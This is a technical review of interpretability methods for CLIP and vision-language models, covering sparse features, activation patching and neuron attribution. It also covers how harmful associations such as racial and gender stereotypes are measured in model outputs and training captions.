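Here g is how much the gap between the scores for "sad" and "happy" would change if each of the layer's activations rose slightly. The estimate covers all the features at once, and in the team's case studies it correlated at 0.8 with the effect of actually removing them. The two features with the largest effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The feature for wanting to be alone therefore helped to produce the word "sad", which is a causal link between two concepts that have separate features.

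The team also compared features with units. For 82% of a random sample of features, even the most correlated unit had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Most of 50 randomly chosen units responded in several unrelated contexts, whereas Goh and colleagues had been able to interpret most of their sample of CLIP units. The case for giving up on single units was always stronger for language models than for CLIP.

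### Measuring how focused a CLIP feature is

CLIP therefore needed evidence of its own. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained dictionaries on the activations that ImageNet pictures produce in a vision-transformer version of CLIP. In place of the penalty, they kept only the strongest activations, an average of 20 per picture, and set the others to zero. They then scored each unit and feature by how similar its activating pictures are:

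score = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

The sums run over all pairs of different pictures n and m. The number aₙ is the activation for picture n, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of the two pictures' embeddings in DINOv2, a separate image network. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. A feature that is silent for most pictures could then never score near 1, as some of theirs do.)

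Suppose a feature activates at 1 for two photographs of parrots and at 0.1 for one of a ruler. The similarity is 0.9 between the parrot photographs and 0.05 between each of them and the ruler photograph. The score is (0.9 + 0.005 + 0.005) / 1.2 = 0.76. If the feature also activated at 1 for the ruler, the score would be 1 / 3 = 0.33.

In each of the five layers tested, the best single unit scored 0.01. The best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the dictionary had as many features as the layer had units, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. Pach and colleagues also showed people pairs of image grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated a unit or feature, and asked which grid was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56%, close to chance, when the two scores were nearly equal, and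 94% when they were far apart.

The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 probably overstates the difference between units and sparse features. If a unit's activations spread evenly around zero, its rescaled value is near 0.5 for a typical picture. Every picture then counts, and the unit's score drifts towards the average similarity of random pictures. A sparse feature is at 0 for most pictures, so they drop out of the sum. The score therefore depends on how often something activates as well as on how many concepts it mixes. The "units" here were also mostly entries in the vector that passes from one layer to the next. Templeton and colleagues note that, to a first approximation, single entries of such a vector have no special meaning, so the 0.01 does not contradict what Goh and colleagues found in a different type of CLIP.

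The score rewards features whose images have similar DINOv2 representations, which is also a problem for studying links between concepts. CLIP's Spider-Man unit would presumably score badly, because its photographs, drawings and written words look so different from one another. A feature that linked a religion with scenes of violence would also score badly. Discarding low-scoring features would therefore be a mistake when searching for harmful associations.

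Pach and colleagues also tested how changing features in CLIP affects the text that LLaVA writes. LLaVA is a vision-language model that uses CLIP to process images and a language model to write answers. They gave it a blank white picture, asked for a short love poem, and raised a "pencil" feature in CLIP. As the value rose, the poem took on attributes of pencils and then became a poem about pencils. When they forced a "knife" feature to negative values, LLaVA left the knives out of its description of a cutting board but still mentioned the strawberries.

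They repeated the test across 1,000 features, asking for a one-word answer and measuring how well the word matched the pictures that activate the feature. The average similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259, on a scale where random pairs of pictures and category names score 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283. The features influence the output about their own concepts. To test a link between concepts, the team would have had to raise one feature and ask about another concept, such as by raising a campaign-hat feature and asking who is in the picture.

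### Features that join pictures and captions

The 2021 study fed CLIP's image network pictures of words, so it did not test whether real text and real images share features in the space where CLIP compares them. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on 600,000 embeddings of everyday photographs and their captions, for CLIP and three other models. For each feature, they calculated the share of total activation that came from images, from 0 (text only) to 1 (images only). Most features were near 0 or 1, and these features accounted for nearly all the activation.

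This seems to conflict with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to both text and images. The difference might arise because Claude processes text and images in one network, while CLIP has a separate network for each.

CLIP still matches pictures with captions, so something has to connect the two groups of features. For an image feature i and a text feature j, Papadimitriou and colleagues calculate a *bridge score*:

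Bᵢⱼ = (average of zᵢ × zⱼ over true image–caption pairs) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the image's activation on feature i, and zⱼ is the caption's activation on feature j. The score is high if the two features activate for matching inputs and their directions are close. For example, a feature for pictures of surfboards connects to a cluster of text features for different descriptions of surfing.

The bridge scores for all pairs of features add up, apart from reconstruction error, to CLIP's average similarity between images and their own captions. The embedding of an image or caption is approximately the sum of its features' activations times their directions, so the dot product of an image embedding and a caption embedding is approximately a sum with one term, zᵢ zⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ), for every pair of features. Each bridge score is the amount that one pair contributes to the average similarity.

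The averaging is a weakness when searching for bias. Two features with a cosine of 0.3 that both have an activation of 2 on 1% of image–caption pairs score 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012. Two features with a cosine of 0.05 that both have an activation of 2 on 10% of the pairs score 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so they rank higher although their directions are barely related. The average also covers only captions that people wrote for the photographs. If nobody captioned a picture of a mosque with the word "attack", a link between the two adds nothing to the score, even if CLIP would give such a caption a high match. In that case the researcher has to look at the cosine between the features directly.

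The autoencoder may also be partly responsible for the division into image and text features. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested each direction as a classifier that separates image embeddings from text embeddings. Many directions did hardly better than guessing, so they are almost at right angles to whatever distinguishes the two types of input, even though their features activated for only one type. The researchers explain that the autoencoder keeps only the strongest activations. If images produce slightly higher values than captions along some direction, the autoencoder will keep the image values and drop the caption values. A feature labelled "images only" can therefore have a direction that means much the same thing for text.

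### Different runs give different dictionaries

A more basic objection is that the features may be products of the autoencoder rather than the model. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five dictionaries on the same activations from SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other random choices in training. For each pair of dictionaries, they matched the features one to one to maximize total cosine similarity. The matched features had an average similarity of 0.16, where identical dictionaries would score 1.

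They reply that most of the 4,096 features hardly matter. The 512 most used accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and among these the similarity was 0.92. They recommend treating the rest with caution, though some of these had clear meanings, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts. This is reassuring about features such as "red" or "two women", but less so for a search for harmful links, because a feature for a small religious group is more likely to be among the rarely used ones.

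Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects either, since two features can point the same way and activate for different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from an image network, separately removed its partner from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output:

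error = Σ |δ′ − δ|² / Σ |δ|²

Here δ is the change caused by removing the first feature, δ′ is the change caused by removing its partner, and the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, so it would only just pass if removing the partner had the same effect at half the strength.

Li ran the test on the image half of SigLIP, a model trained on captioned images much as CLIP was, and on DINOv2. In SigLIP, 41% of the 2,560 pairs passed. In DINOv2, 12% passed for a middle layer and 70% for a late layer with a smaller dictionary. No pair passed when the partner came from a dictionary with random directions, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Only a third of the sampled SigLIP features had partners that passed in all four of the other dictionaries. The result of removing a feature to reduce bias may therefore depend on the seed.

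The test also yielded a cheaper check, which compares what the two features add at the layer itself:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

In this formula, c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely their activations agree across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 2 − 1.71 = 0.29, which exceeds the limit of 0.25 even though the directions are almost the same. The rule mispredicted the outcome of the full test for at most 34 of the 2,560 pairs in any setting.

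Li's results suggest that larger dictionaries are less repeatable. For the same late layer of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with 6,144 features and 70% with half as many. But the larger dictionaries for Claude had features for rarer concepts, so a researcher looking for links that involve rare concepts would want a large one. Li's evidence is a single comparison, with autoencoders trained on only 4,000 images, and more data might narrow the gap.

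Dictionaries may also differ without any of them being wrong, just as two people may divide San Francisco into different neighbourhoods. Li cites Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that groups of directions recur across seeds even when single features don't. But Li could not establish whether matched features keep their meaning, because the test images had labels only for common objects, and more than nine in ten of the sampled features fitted none of these labels consistently.

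### Directions learned from labelled examples

Researchers who know which concept they want don't need a dictionary. They can collect pictures with and without the concept and find the direction in the network's activations that separates the two groups, often by training a classifier called a *linear probe*. The simplest method is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's.

In the earlier example, the politician's picture gives (5.2, 1.4) with the hat and (4, 3) without it. The difference is (1.2, −1.6), exactly twice the hat's direction. If the researcher instead compares photographs of the politician in his hat with photographs of empty rooms, which give (0, 0), the difference is (5.2, 1.4). This has a cosine of 0.93 with the politician's direction and only 0.37 with the hat's. The resulting "hat" direction would respond strongly to the politician even without his hat,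 and a careless researcher would report a link between the two that came from the choice of pictures.

Labelled directions have an advantage over sparse features for rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary would need about a billion active features to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A probe for that concept needs only enough labelled examples. But probes detect only the concepts that researchers thought to label, so they could not have revealed an unexpected link such as the one between Russia and Pepe the Frog.

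To learn which method detects a given concept better, we would need to compare the methods directly. Neither study did this. Pach and colleagues compared their features with single units, and Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five ways of learning a dictionary.

A probe that works well may also pick up information that the model doesn't use. In the two-unit example, the caption (1, 0) multiplies the second unit by zero. A probe that read only the second unit could tell the politician (3) from the hat (−4) perfectly, but changing that unit wouldn't change the caption's match. To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, the researcher has to add or subtract it and measure the change in the output, as with a feature.

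## Units in models that answer questions about images, 2023 to 2026

CLIP can only score captions that a user supplies. A vision-language model writes its own answer, so it can produce an association that nobody put on a list of options. LLaVA is a typical example, and Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, describe its three parts. An image encoder, such as the image half of CLIP, turns the picture into a list of vectors. A translation layer (researchers usually call it a projection) converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words:

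H = W · g(image)

Here g is the encoder, W is a learned table and H is the list of translated vectors. The language model receives H followed by the vectors for the user's question and generates the answer one token at a time. It processes the photograph much as it would a few hundred unfamiliar words at the start of the prompt.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models like LLaVA, which attach an image encoder to an already trained language model, from "native" models such as GPT-4o, which are trained on images and text from the beginning. Llama-3.2-Vision uses a third design, in which extra attention layers in the language model take the encoder's output as input.

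If a photograph of a campaign hat leads a model like LLaVA to name a politician, the link could be in any of the three parts. The encoder may produce similar vectors for the hat and the politician. The translation layer may move the hat's vectors towards the politician's name. Or the language model may receive vectors that represent only the hat and produce the name because it learned the link from its training text.

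### Units that turn pictures into words

In 2023, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a model that combined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with BEIT, an encoder trained only on images. The model's developers had frozen both and trained a single linear layer on captioned pictures to translate between them. Any link between words inside GPT-J therefore came from text.

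The team first checked whether the translation layer turned pictures into recognizable words. For 1,000 images, they found the five vocabulary items nearest to each translated vector and used CLIP to score how well these matched the picture. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 23.62 for the model's own captions. So the vectors entering GPT-J did not resemble the words for what the picture showed, and the conversion into language had to happen inside GPT-J.

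To find the units responsible, the researchers gave every unit an *attribution score* for a chosen word in the caption:

score = activation × (change in the word's score per unit of activation)

The score multiplies a unit's activation by a gradient, which measures how much the output word depends on the unit. A unit with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 2, while one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 scores only 0.1. Schwettmann and colleagues call the score a rough heuristic for the effect of setting the unit to zero, since the true effect may not be linear. Templeton and colleagues later used the same kind of estimate for features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

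A unit's output weights also determine which words it makes more likely. Unit 2019 in layer 14 responds to horses in pictures and promotes "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". GPT-J already linked horses with racing before it was given any images, and the unit applies the same link to pictures. Only about half of the high-scoring units promoted mostly recognizable English words, and the team left the others out of its analysis of meanings.

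They then ablated units in order of their scores. Removing the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the units in GPT-J, cut the probability of the caption word by 80% on average. Removing 6,400 random units from the same layers barely changed it. This is good evidence that the units help to cause the word, but the experiment removed thousands of units to get this effect and did not find a single "horse neuron". The study also covers only one model, which is an unusual one.

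Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for such units in LLaVA and a similar model, InstructBLIP, in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*. Their score multiplies a unit's activation, just before the model writes a word, by how strongly the unit's output weights promote that word. The score ignores any effect the unit has through later layers, which is probably why their units were mostly in late layers, while most of the top units in GPT-J were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

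For a photograph of a church in the snow, the top unit in LLaVA promoted "church", the second promoted words such as "religious" and "Catholic", and the third promoted words such as "Luther" and "Bishop", although the picture showed no bishop. Pan and colleagues also report that their units promote words more similar to the caption word than Schwettmann's units do. But their score is higher for units that promote the caption word, so the comparison is partly circular.

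Their interventions are more informative, although shown on only a handful of images. In one test, they added random noise to the output weights of the top five units for a noun in a caption about a tree. Disturbing the units for "tree" produced repetitive nonsense, disturbing those for "leaves" produced a fairly fluent caption without the word, and disturbing five random units changed nothing. They then adjusted the weights of the "bird" units in LLaVA to promote "cat" instead. The edited model described a different photograph, of a pigeon in a puddle, as "a cat sitting in a puddle of water". Its caption for a picture of a river without birds did not change.

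When researchers changed "cat" to "food" in InstructBLIP, the model described "a white food sleeping in a tree". The edit replaced the word, but the rest of the caption still described a cat. This does not show that the edited model saw a cat. Editing units this late in the process may stop a model from naming a politician without removing whatever connected him to the hat.

### Sorting units into visual, text and multimodal

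Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, counted the units of each kind across a whole model. They ran 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions through a version of LLaVA 1.5 with 352,256 units and, for each unit, kept the 50 samples that activated it most strongly. They scaled activations to a range of 0 to 10. A sample counted as visually activated if more than four image positions exceeded 2, and as text-activated if more than two text positions exceeded 3.

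The team then calculated four proportions for each unit. If 25 of a unit's 50 samples activated it only through the picture, 10 only through the text, 10 through both and 5 through neither, it would be 50% visual, 20% text, 20% multimodal and 10% unknown. The table gives the share of units for which one of these proportions exceeded 80%. The team repeated the count on a second vision-language model, InternVL 2.5.

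| Kind of unit | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No kind above 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% |

More than two thirds of the units in each model did not clearly fit any category. In both models, visual and text units were more common in early and middle layers, while multimodal units were more common in late layers.

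"Multimodal" here means only that a unit activates at both image and text positions. A unit usually responded to the same thing in both, such as doughnuts in the picture and "doughnuts" in the description, but the sorting rule doesn't require this, and one multimodal unit responded to both doughnuts and carrots. The proportions also depend on the chosen thresholds and on the strongest 0.2% of samples.

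To check the results, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each unit from five samples that activated it strongly, then had other programs use the description to predict the unit's activations on new samples. For images, a segmentation program marked the region that matched the description. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.160 for visual units, 0.240 for text units and 0.235 for multimodal units, where 1 would be perfect. Descriptions based on random samples reached 0.140, 0.149 and 0.175, so choosing strongly activating samples hardly helped for visual units.

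In the other check, deleting the 14.6% of units most likely to be "unknown" lowered accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%, while deleting the same number of random units lowered it to 54.3%. The unknown units matter less than average, but they do contribute to accuracy. The team reports no such test for the visual, text and multimodal groups, so those labels describe when a unit responds but not what it contributes to an answer.

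### Copying activations from one run to another

Deleting a unit can show that an answer depends on it, and *activation patching* can show what information an activation carries. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the second run finish. If the second run's answer changes to match the first input, the copied activation carried the information that made the answers differ.

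A common version uses noise. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers ran four families of models on a picture, ran them again with enough noise in the image vectors to reduce accuracy to chance, and then restored one component at a time to its original value. With Δ as the score of the correct answer minus the score of an incorrect one,

indirect effect = Δ(patched) − Δ(noisy)

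total effect = Δ(original) − Δ(noisy)

If Δ is 5 for the original picture, 0 with noise and 3 after restoring one layer's output, that output accounts for 3 / 5 = 60% of the total effect. The shares for different components needn't add up to 100%, because one component may pass on information from another.

Noise corrupts the whole image, so a restored component may carry information about a hat, the chair under it or the lighting. *V-SEAM* (2025) instead changes one object, attribute or relation in the image before patching. This is better for studying links between concepts because the two runs differ only in what is being studied.

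Where researchers patch matters just as much. In text-only models, they often patch the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested patching at different positions in nine vision-language models, with 100 samples each, using images that conflicted with what the language model would expect. Patching the last position left 90 to 98% of answers unchanged. Patching only the image positions had nearly the same effect as patching everything, while patching the text positions changed at most 2% of answers.

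Other studies still use the last position, including *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which swaps activations between runs in which a model answers from the picture, such as "blue" for a blue strawberry, and runs in which it answers "red" from prior knowledge. Differences in the pairs of runs may explain why the studies disagree. Whatever the reason, a researcher who patched only the last position and saw no change could not conclude that a link was absent.

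### From a face to facts about the person

The most thorough patching studies have examined links between a person and facts about them. Cohen and colleagues collected 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with questions about each. They asked a model only about subjects it could name from the picture, either by name ("Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?") or with a photograph ("Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?"). The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA answered 45.3% correctly from the name and 27.6% from the photograph. When asked for a spouse or parent, it often gave the name of the person in the picture.

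To find out at which layers LLaVA uses the image, the team ran it on two pictures, asking it to identify the subject of each, and copied the activations at the image positions from one run into the other at a chosen layer. When they copied at or before layer 14 of 32, the model always named the subject of the picture the activations came from. For example, a Spotify logo could replace LeBron James after 13 layers of processing. The outcome switched at about layer 20, and copying after layer 25 had no effect because the identity had already moved to later positions in the prompt. The model therefore has few layers left in which to look up a fact about the subject.

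Another experiment tested how much identifying information the encoder and translation layer already provide. The researchers froze the image vectors at their initial values until layer 20, so the language model could read them but not process them further before then. One of LLaVA's relatives, with an encoder called SigLIP, still identified almost half of the subjects it had recognized before, and a version with CLIP still identified over 30%. For those subjects, the image vectors already contained the identity when they entered the language model. This is compatible with the finding that GPT-J's image vectors resembled no words, because those vectors came from an encoder that had never seen a caption, and because a vector can identify a person without resembling the person's name.

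The model answered some questions better with a photograph. For example, a picture of an athlete in the French national team's kit helped it say that he spoke French. The researchers treat this as a complication. It is also a small, harmless example of a link from clothing to a fact about the wearer, though they did not test how much the shirt contributed.

Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 models and found that 11 answered factual questions less accurately from pictures than from names. Some drops were small (GPT-4o fell from 77% to 73%), but LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 44% to 28%. They attribute the large drops to late recognition. A text-only model looks up facts about a name in its early layers, but LLaVA-type models don't identify who is in the picture until the middle layers, too late to use those early layers for the lookup.

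A test of this explanation used questions that three LLaVA-type models got wrong and their original language models got right. Copying the early-layer outputs for the written name from the language model into the vision-language model recovered 35% of the difference in accuracy. Copying them to random positions recovered 16%, so part of the gain seems to come from inserting the name anywhere. The result supports the explanation but leaves most of the difference unexplained.

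Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had far more training on images, used the same early and late layers for pictures as for names. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. The team studied image and text versions of five tasks, including facts about people and landmarks. For each version, they searched Gemma-3-12B and two other models for the smallest set of attention heads and units that reproduced at least 80% of the model's performance. On average, the sets for the image and text versions of a task overlapped by only 18%.

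Both findings can be true because Venhoff and colleagues compared whole layers, while Nikankin and colleagues compared individual heads and units. Two questions can use different units in the same layer. Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts of the sets of heads and units between the picture and text versions of a question. The parts that process the question and produce the answer were interchangeable, even though they consisted largely of different units, but the parts that process the picture or written name were not. Removing the units behind an unwanted association with a written name may therefore leave the association in place for photographs of the same person.

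Tracing an association between concepts requires more detail than whole layers provide. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replaced the units in each layer of Gemma-3-4B's language model with a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to compute a layer's output from its input using a few features at a time. This let them calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Their case studies include an association between Mars and the space shuttle. Features that combined visual and semantic content appeared only in higher layers, which fits where multimodal units appear in LLaVA.

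Yang and colleagues confirmed their circuits, which people assembled by hand, by changing features and inspecting the model's predictions. They ran these experiments with transcoders in the model, which makes it only an approximation of the original. The method can suggest a route from one concept to another, but confirming that Gemma itself uses the route would require intervening in the unmodified network.

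### A campaign hat and a politician

Suppose a user shows a LLaVA-type model a photograph of a politician's campaign hat on an empty chair, with the slogan out of view, and asks whom the picture brings to mind. The model names the politician. Let Δ be the score of his name minus the score of a rival's name when the model begins its answer. In this invented example, Δ is 5 for the original photograph and 0 for an edited copy with a plain hat in the same place.

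Patching alone will not locate the link. If the researcher copies the image vectors from the campaign-hat run into the plain-hat run at the point where they enter the language model, Δ will rise to 5 no matter where the link is, because the two runs differ only in those vectors. The researcher also needs to know whether those vectors already represent the politician or only a hat.

For that, they can learn the politician's direction from labelled photographs of him and of similar people, all bareheaded, once in the encoder's output and once after the translation layer. They then remove this direction from the campaign hat's vectors at one point or the other and let the model finish. In a further run, they replace the picture with a written description of the hat. Each part would leave a different pattern if it were the only source of the link:

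| Run | Δ if the link is in the encoder | Δ if it is in the translation layer | Δ if it is in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign hat | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Politician's direction removed after the encoder | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Politician's direction removed after the translation layer | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Written description, no picture | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A real model would probably give values in between, since the encoder and the language model may both have learned about the hat from captions and news articles. Removing a single direction may also miss information that the model stores in another form, so a Δ that stays at 5 is weaker evidence than one that falls to 0. Researchers can also test the translation layer by training a new one on captions that never mention the politician, keeping the other two parts fixed, and seeing whether the link disappears. This layer is small, so retraining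 it takes little compute compared with retraining the rest.

If the pattern suggests that the link is in the language model, the attribution score can rank that model's units by how much they promote the politician's name when the picture shows the hat. Ablating the top units should lower Δ. The researcher must also check that the model can still name the politician from his face and still describe the hat. If it fails at either, the ablation has removed a concept rather than the link between the two.

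Ablating attention heads may change only the answers a model gives without first writing out its reasoning. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched the attention heads of Gemma-4-26B one by one on a task in which the model chose between matching objects and matching relations. A few heads accounted for nearly all of the effect. Zeroing the three most important heads for relations reduced the accuracy of direct answers to chance, but accuracy returned to 100% when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

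Written reasoning could restore the link to the politician in the same way. Once the model has written "this is a campaign hat", the rest of the problem is text, and associations its language model learned from text can supply the name. In a useful case of this effect, Venhoff and colleagues raised Pixtral-12B's accuracy on facts from pictures from 36% to 48%, matching its text-only counterpart, by asking it to reason in writing. Researchers who test whether they have removed a harmful link, such as one between a headscarf and terrorism, therefore need to repeat the test with the model reasoning in writing.

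## Finding harmful associations before release: tests of outputs and searches inside the model

Many biased behaviours are hard to foresee. When OpenAI announced its CLIP findings in March 2021, it suggested that tools for examining units might help practitioners discover some harmful associations "ahead of time". The company was still deciding whether and how to release the large versions of CLIP.

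OpenAI did release two smaller versions on the same day, RN50x4 and RN101. Goh and colleagues had found the unit that responds to both terrorism and Islam in RN50x4, so in this case the search came before the release. OpenAI wanted other researchers to study the model, and it published the weights with a warning but left the harmful units in. It later released larger versions, including ViT-L/14, which its staff had tested for bias.

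In those tests, the staff showed CLIP pictures of many people and counted the harmful answers, without examining any units. This is the obvious alternative to searching inside the model. OpenAI's hope matters only if looking inside a model reveals associations that such tests miss, or helps developers remove them.

### Twenty-one labels for a face

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* includes tests of this kind, which Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) describe in *Evaluating CLIP*. The team took 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a set of faces labelled by perceived race, gender and age, and had ViT-L/14 choose one label for each. Fourteen of the labels combined a race and a gender, such as "white male". The team added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious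 person"). Because a suitable label was always available, choosing any of these seven was an offensive mistake.

| Group in FairFace | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave Black faces a non-human label nearly twice as often as faces from the group with the next highest rate. It gave crime-related labels most often to white and Indian faces, which doesn't follow the familiar stereotypes. Men received crime-related labels more often than women (16.5% against 9.8%).

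Competition between the labels may explain part of this pattern. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, note an earlier finding that CLIP matches white people with the label "white" less readily than it matches other people with their groups' labels. Suppose a white man's photograph has a cosine similarity of 0.23 with "suspicious person". CLIP will choose that label if the photograph's similarity with "white male" is 0.22, but not if it is 0.24. A weak match with the group label therefore raises the rate at which CLIP assigns crime-related labels to the group, even if CLIP doesn't associate that group with crime more than it does other groups.

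Agarwal and colleagues showed how much CLIP's classifications depend on the list of labels it is given. CLIP gave 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 a crime-related or non-human label. Adding "child" to the list cut the figure to 14.7% without any change to the network.

The probability cut-off for labels also affects what a test finds. In another test, the team had CLIP label photographs of members of the US Congress from a list of 300 occupations, and kept every label above the cut-off. At 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A developer who tested at 4% and sold the product with a cut-off of 0.5% would miss these labels.

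### Measuring skew across hundreds of words

Three crime labels cover very few of the words that a user might type. Hamidieh and colleagues assembled 374 words about crime, health, work, religion and other subjects, taking some from earlier lists and keeping about 40% of the words that GPT-3.5 suggested. For each of four CLIP-type models, they put each word into a caption such as "a photo of a [word] person", found the 100 FairFace pictures whose embeddings were closest to the caption's, and counted the races and genders in those pictures.

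A common way to turn such counts into one number is MaxSkew, which Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, define as

MaxSkew@k = maxₐ ln(fₐ / fₐ′)

Here fₐ is the share of the top k pictures that show group a, and fₐ′ is the group's share of the whole collection. If 60 of the top 100 pictures for a word show a group that makes up one seventh of the collection, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.143 = 4.2, and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. A perfectly even result scores 0, and the highest possible score with seven equal groups is ln 7, or about 1.95.

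The score depends on k. If the same group accounts for 200 of the top 1,000 pictures, its share is 0.20 and the skew falls to 0.34. The score also reflects only the most overrepresented group, so it doesn't show which group is missing from the results. Hamidieh and colleagues used normalized entropy, which covers all the groups and runs from 0 (one group only) to 1 (an even spread). If the other 40 pictures in the first example are split evenly among the other six groups, the entropy is 0.71.

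Both measures share a weakness. A face doesn't show whether someone is a terrorist, but CLIP would still return its 100 top-ranked pictures for the word, even if every face matched it almost equally badly. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between groups by taking the average similarity between a caption and one group's faces, subtracting the average for everyone else, and dividing by the standard deviation of all the similarities.

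In OpenCLIP, an openly available copy of CLIP's design, Middle Eastern faces scored 1.05 for "terrorist". The strongest crime-related word for Black faces was "felon", at 0.37, and for white faces it was "psychopath", at 0.32. If the similarities follow bell curves of about equal width, a score of 1.05 means a randomly chosen Middle Eastern face matches "terrorist" better than a randomly chosen other face about 77% of the time. The 2021 study of units had not measured how closely photographs of people match a harmful word.

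Hamidieh and colleagues argue that only the model's biases can explain the associations, because the pictures show nothing but faces. This goes a little too far, since faces also differ in beards, head coverings, expressions and lighting. CLIP may be responding to a feature, such as beards, that is more common in the pictures of one group. The result would be just as harmful, but the remedy might differ, and counting the top 100 pictures can't show whether CLIP is responding to the group itself or to such a feature.

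### Tracing a stereotype to the captions

A developer can also look for harmful associations in the captions before training starts. OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data and has described it inconsistently. The 2021 announcement calls it "a curated subset of the internet", while *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* calls the image-caption pairs "unfiltered and uncurated". Outsiders have therefore worked mostly on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million images with captions.

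Hamidieh and colleagues searched a collection of captions for those that contained both an occupation and a gendered pronoun. Of 18,742 such captions with "nurse", 69.0% had a female pronoun, and of 11,939 with "CEO", 74.2% had a male one. They present this imbalance as a possible source of OpenCLIP's stereotypes. However, the version they tested was trained on LAION-2B, a different and much larger collection, so the counts are only indirect evidence of where its stereotypes came from.

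Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people shown in the dataset's pictures. A detection program found them, and classifiers assigned a perceived gender and race or ethnicity to almost 200 million. Two people who checked a sample agreed with each other on race or ethnicity only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier (0.654 against 0.638, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the disagreements probably reflect ambiguous categories as much as classifier errors.

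The team then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. The share of Middle Eastern people among the matching pictures was 206% higher than in the whole collection, or about three times as high. The share of Black people was 51% higher, and the shares of white and East Asian people were both 22% lower. Girrbach and colleagues say this confirms the findings of Agarwal and colleagues. The pattern fits the result for "terrorist" in OpenCLIP well, but in the 2021 tests by Agarwal and colleagues, white faces received crime labels more often than Black or Middle Eastern ones.

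Their second analysis compared gender associations in the data with those in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated how often the word occurred with pictures of women only rather than men only, and measured whether its embedding in CLIP lay closer to pictures of women or of men. The two numbers correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures, so a straight-line fit to the data predicts 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias.

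Counting pictures and captions, without examining the model's internals, predicts more than half of the variation in gender bias. The rest might come from indirect associations, or from words that gain a gendered meaning from the contexts they appear in. The study has no matching result for race because too few categories occurred often enough with people who weren't white. The team also didn't change the captions and retrain a model, so the correlation doesn't show how much bias a cleaner dataset would remove.

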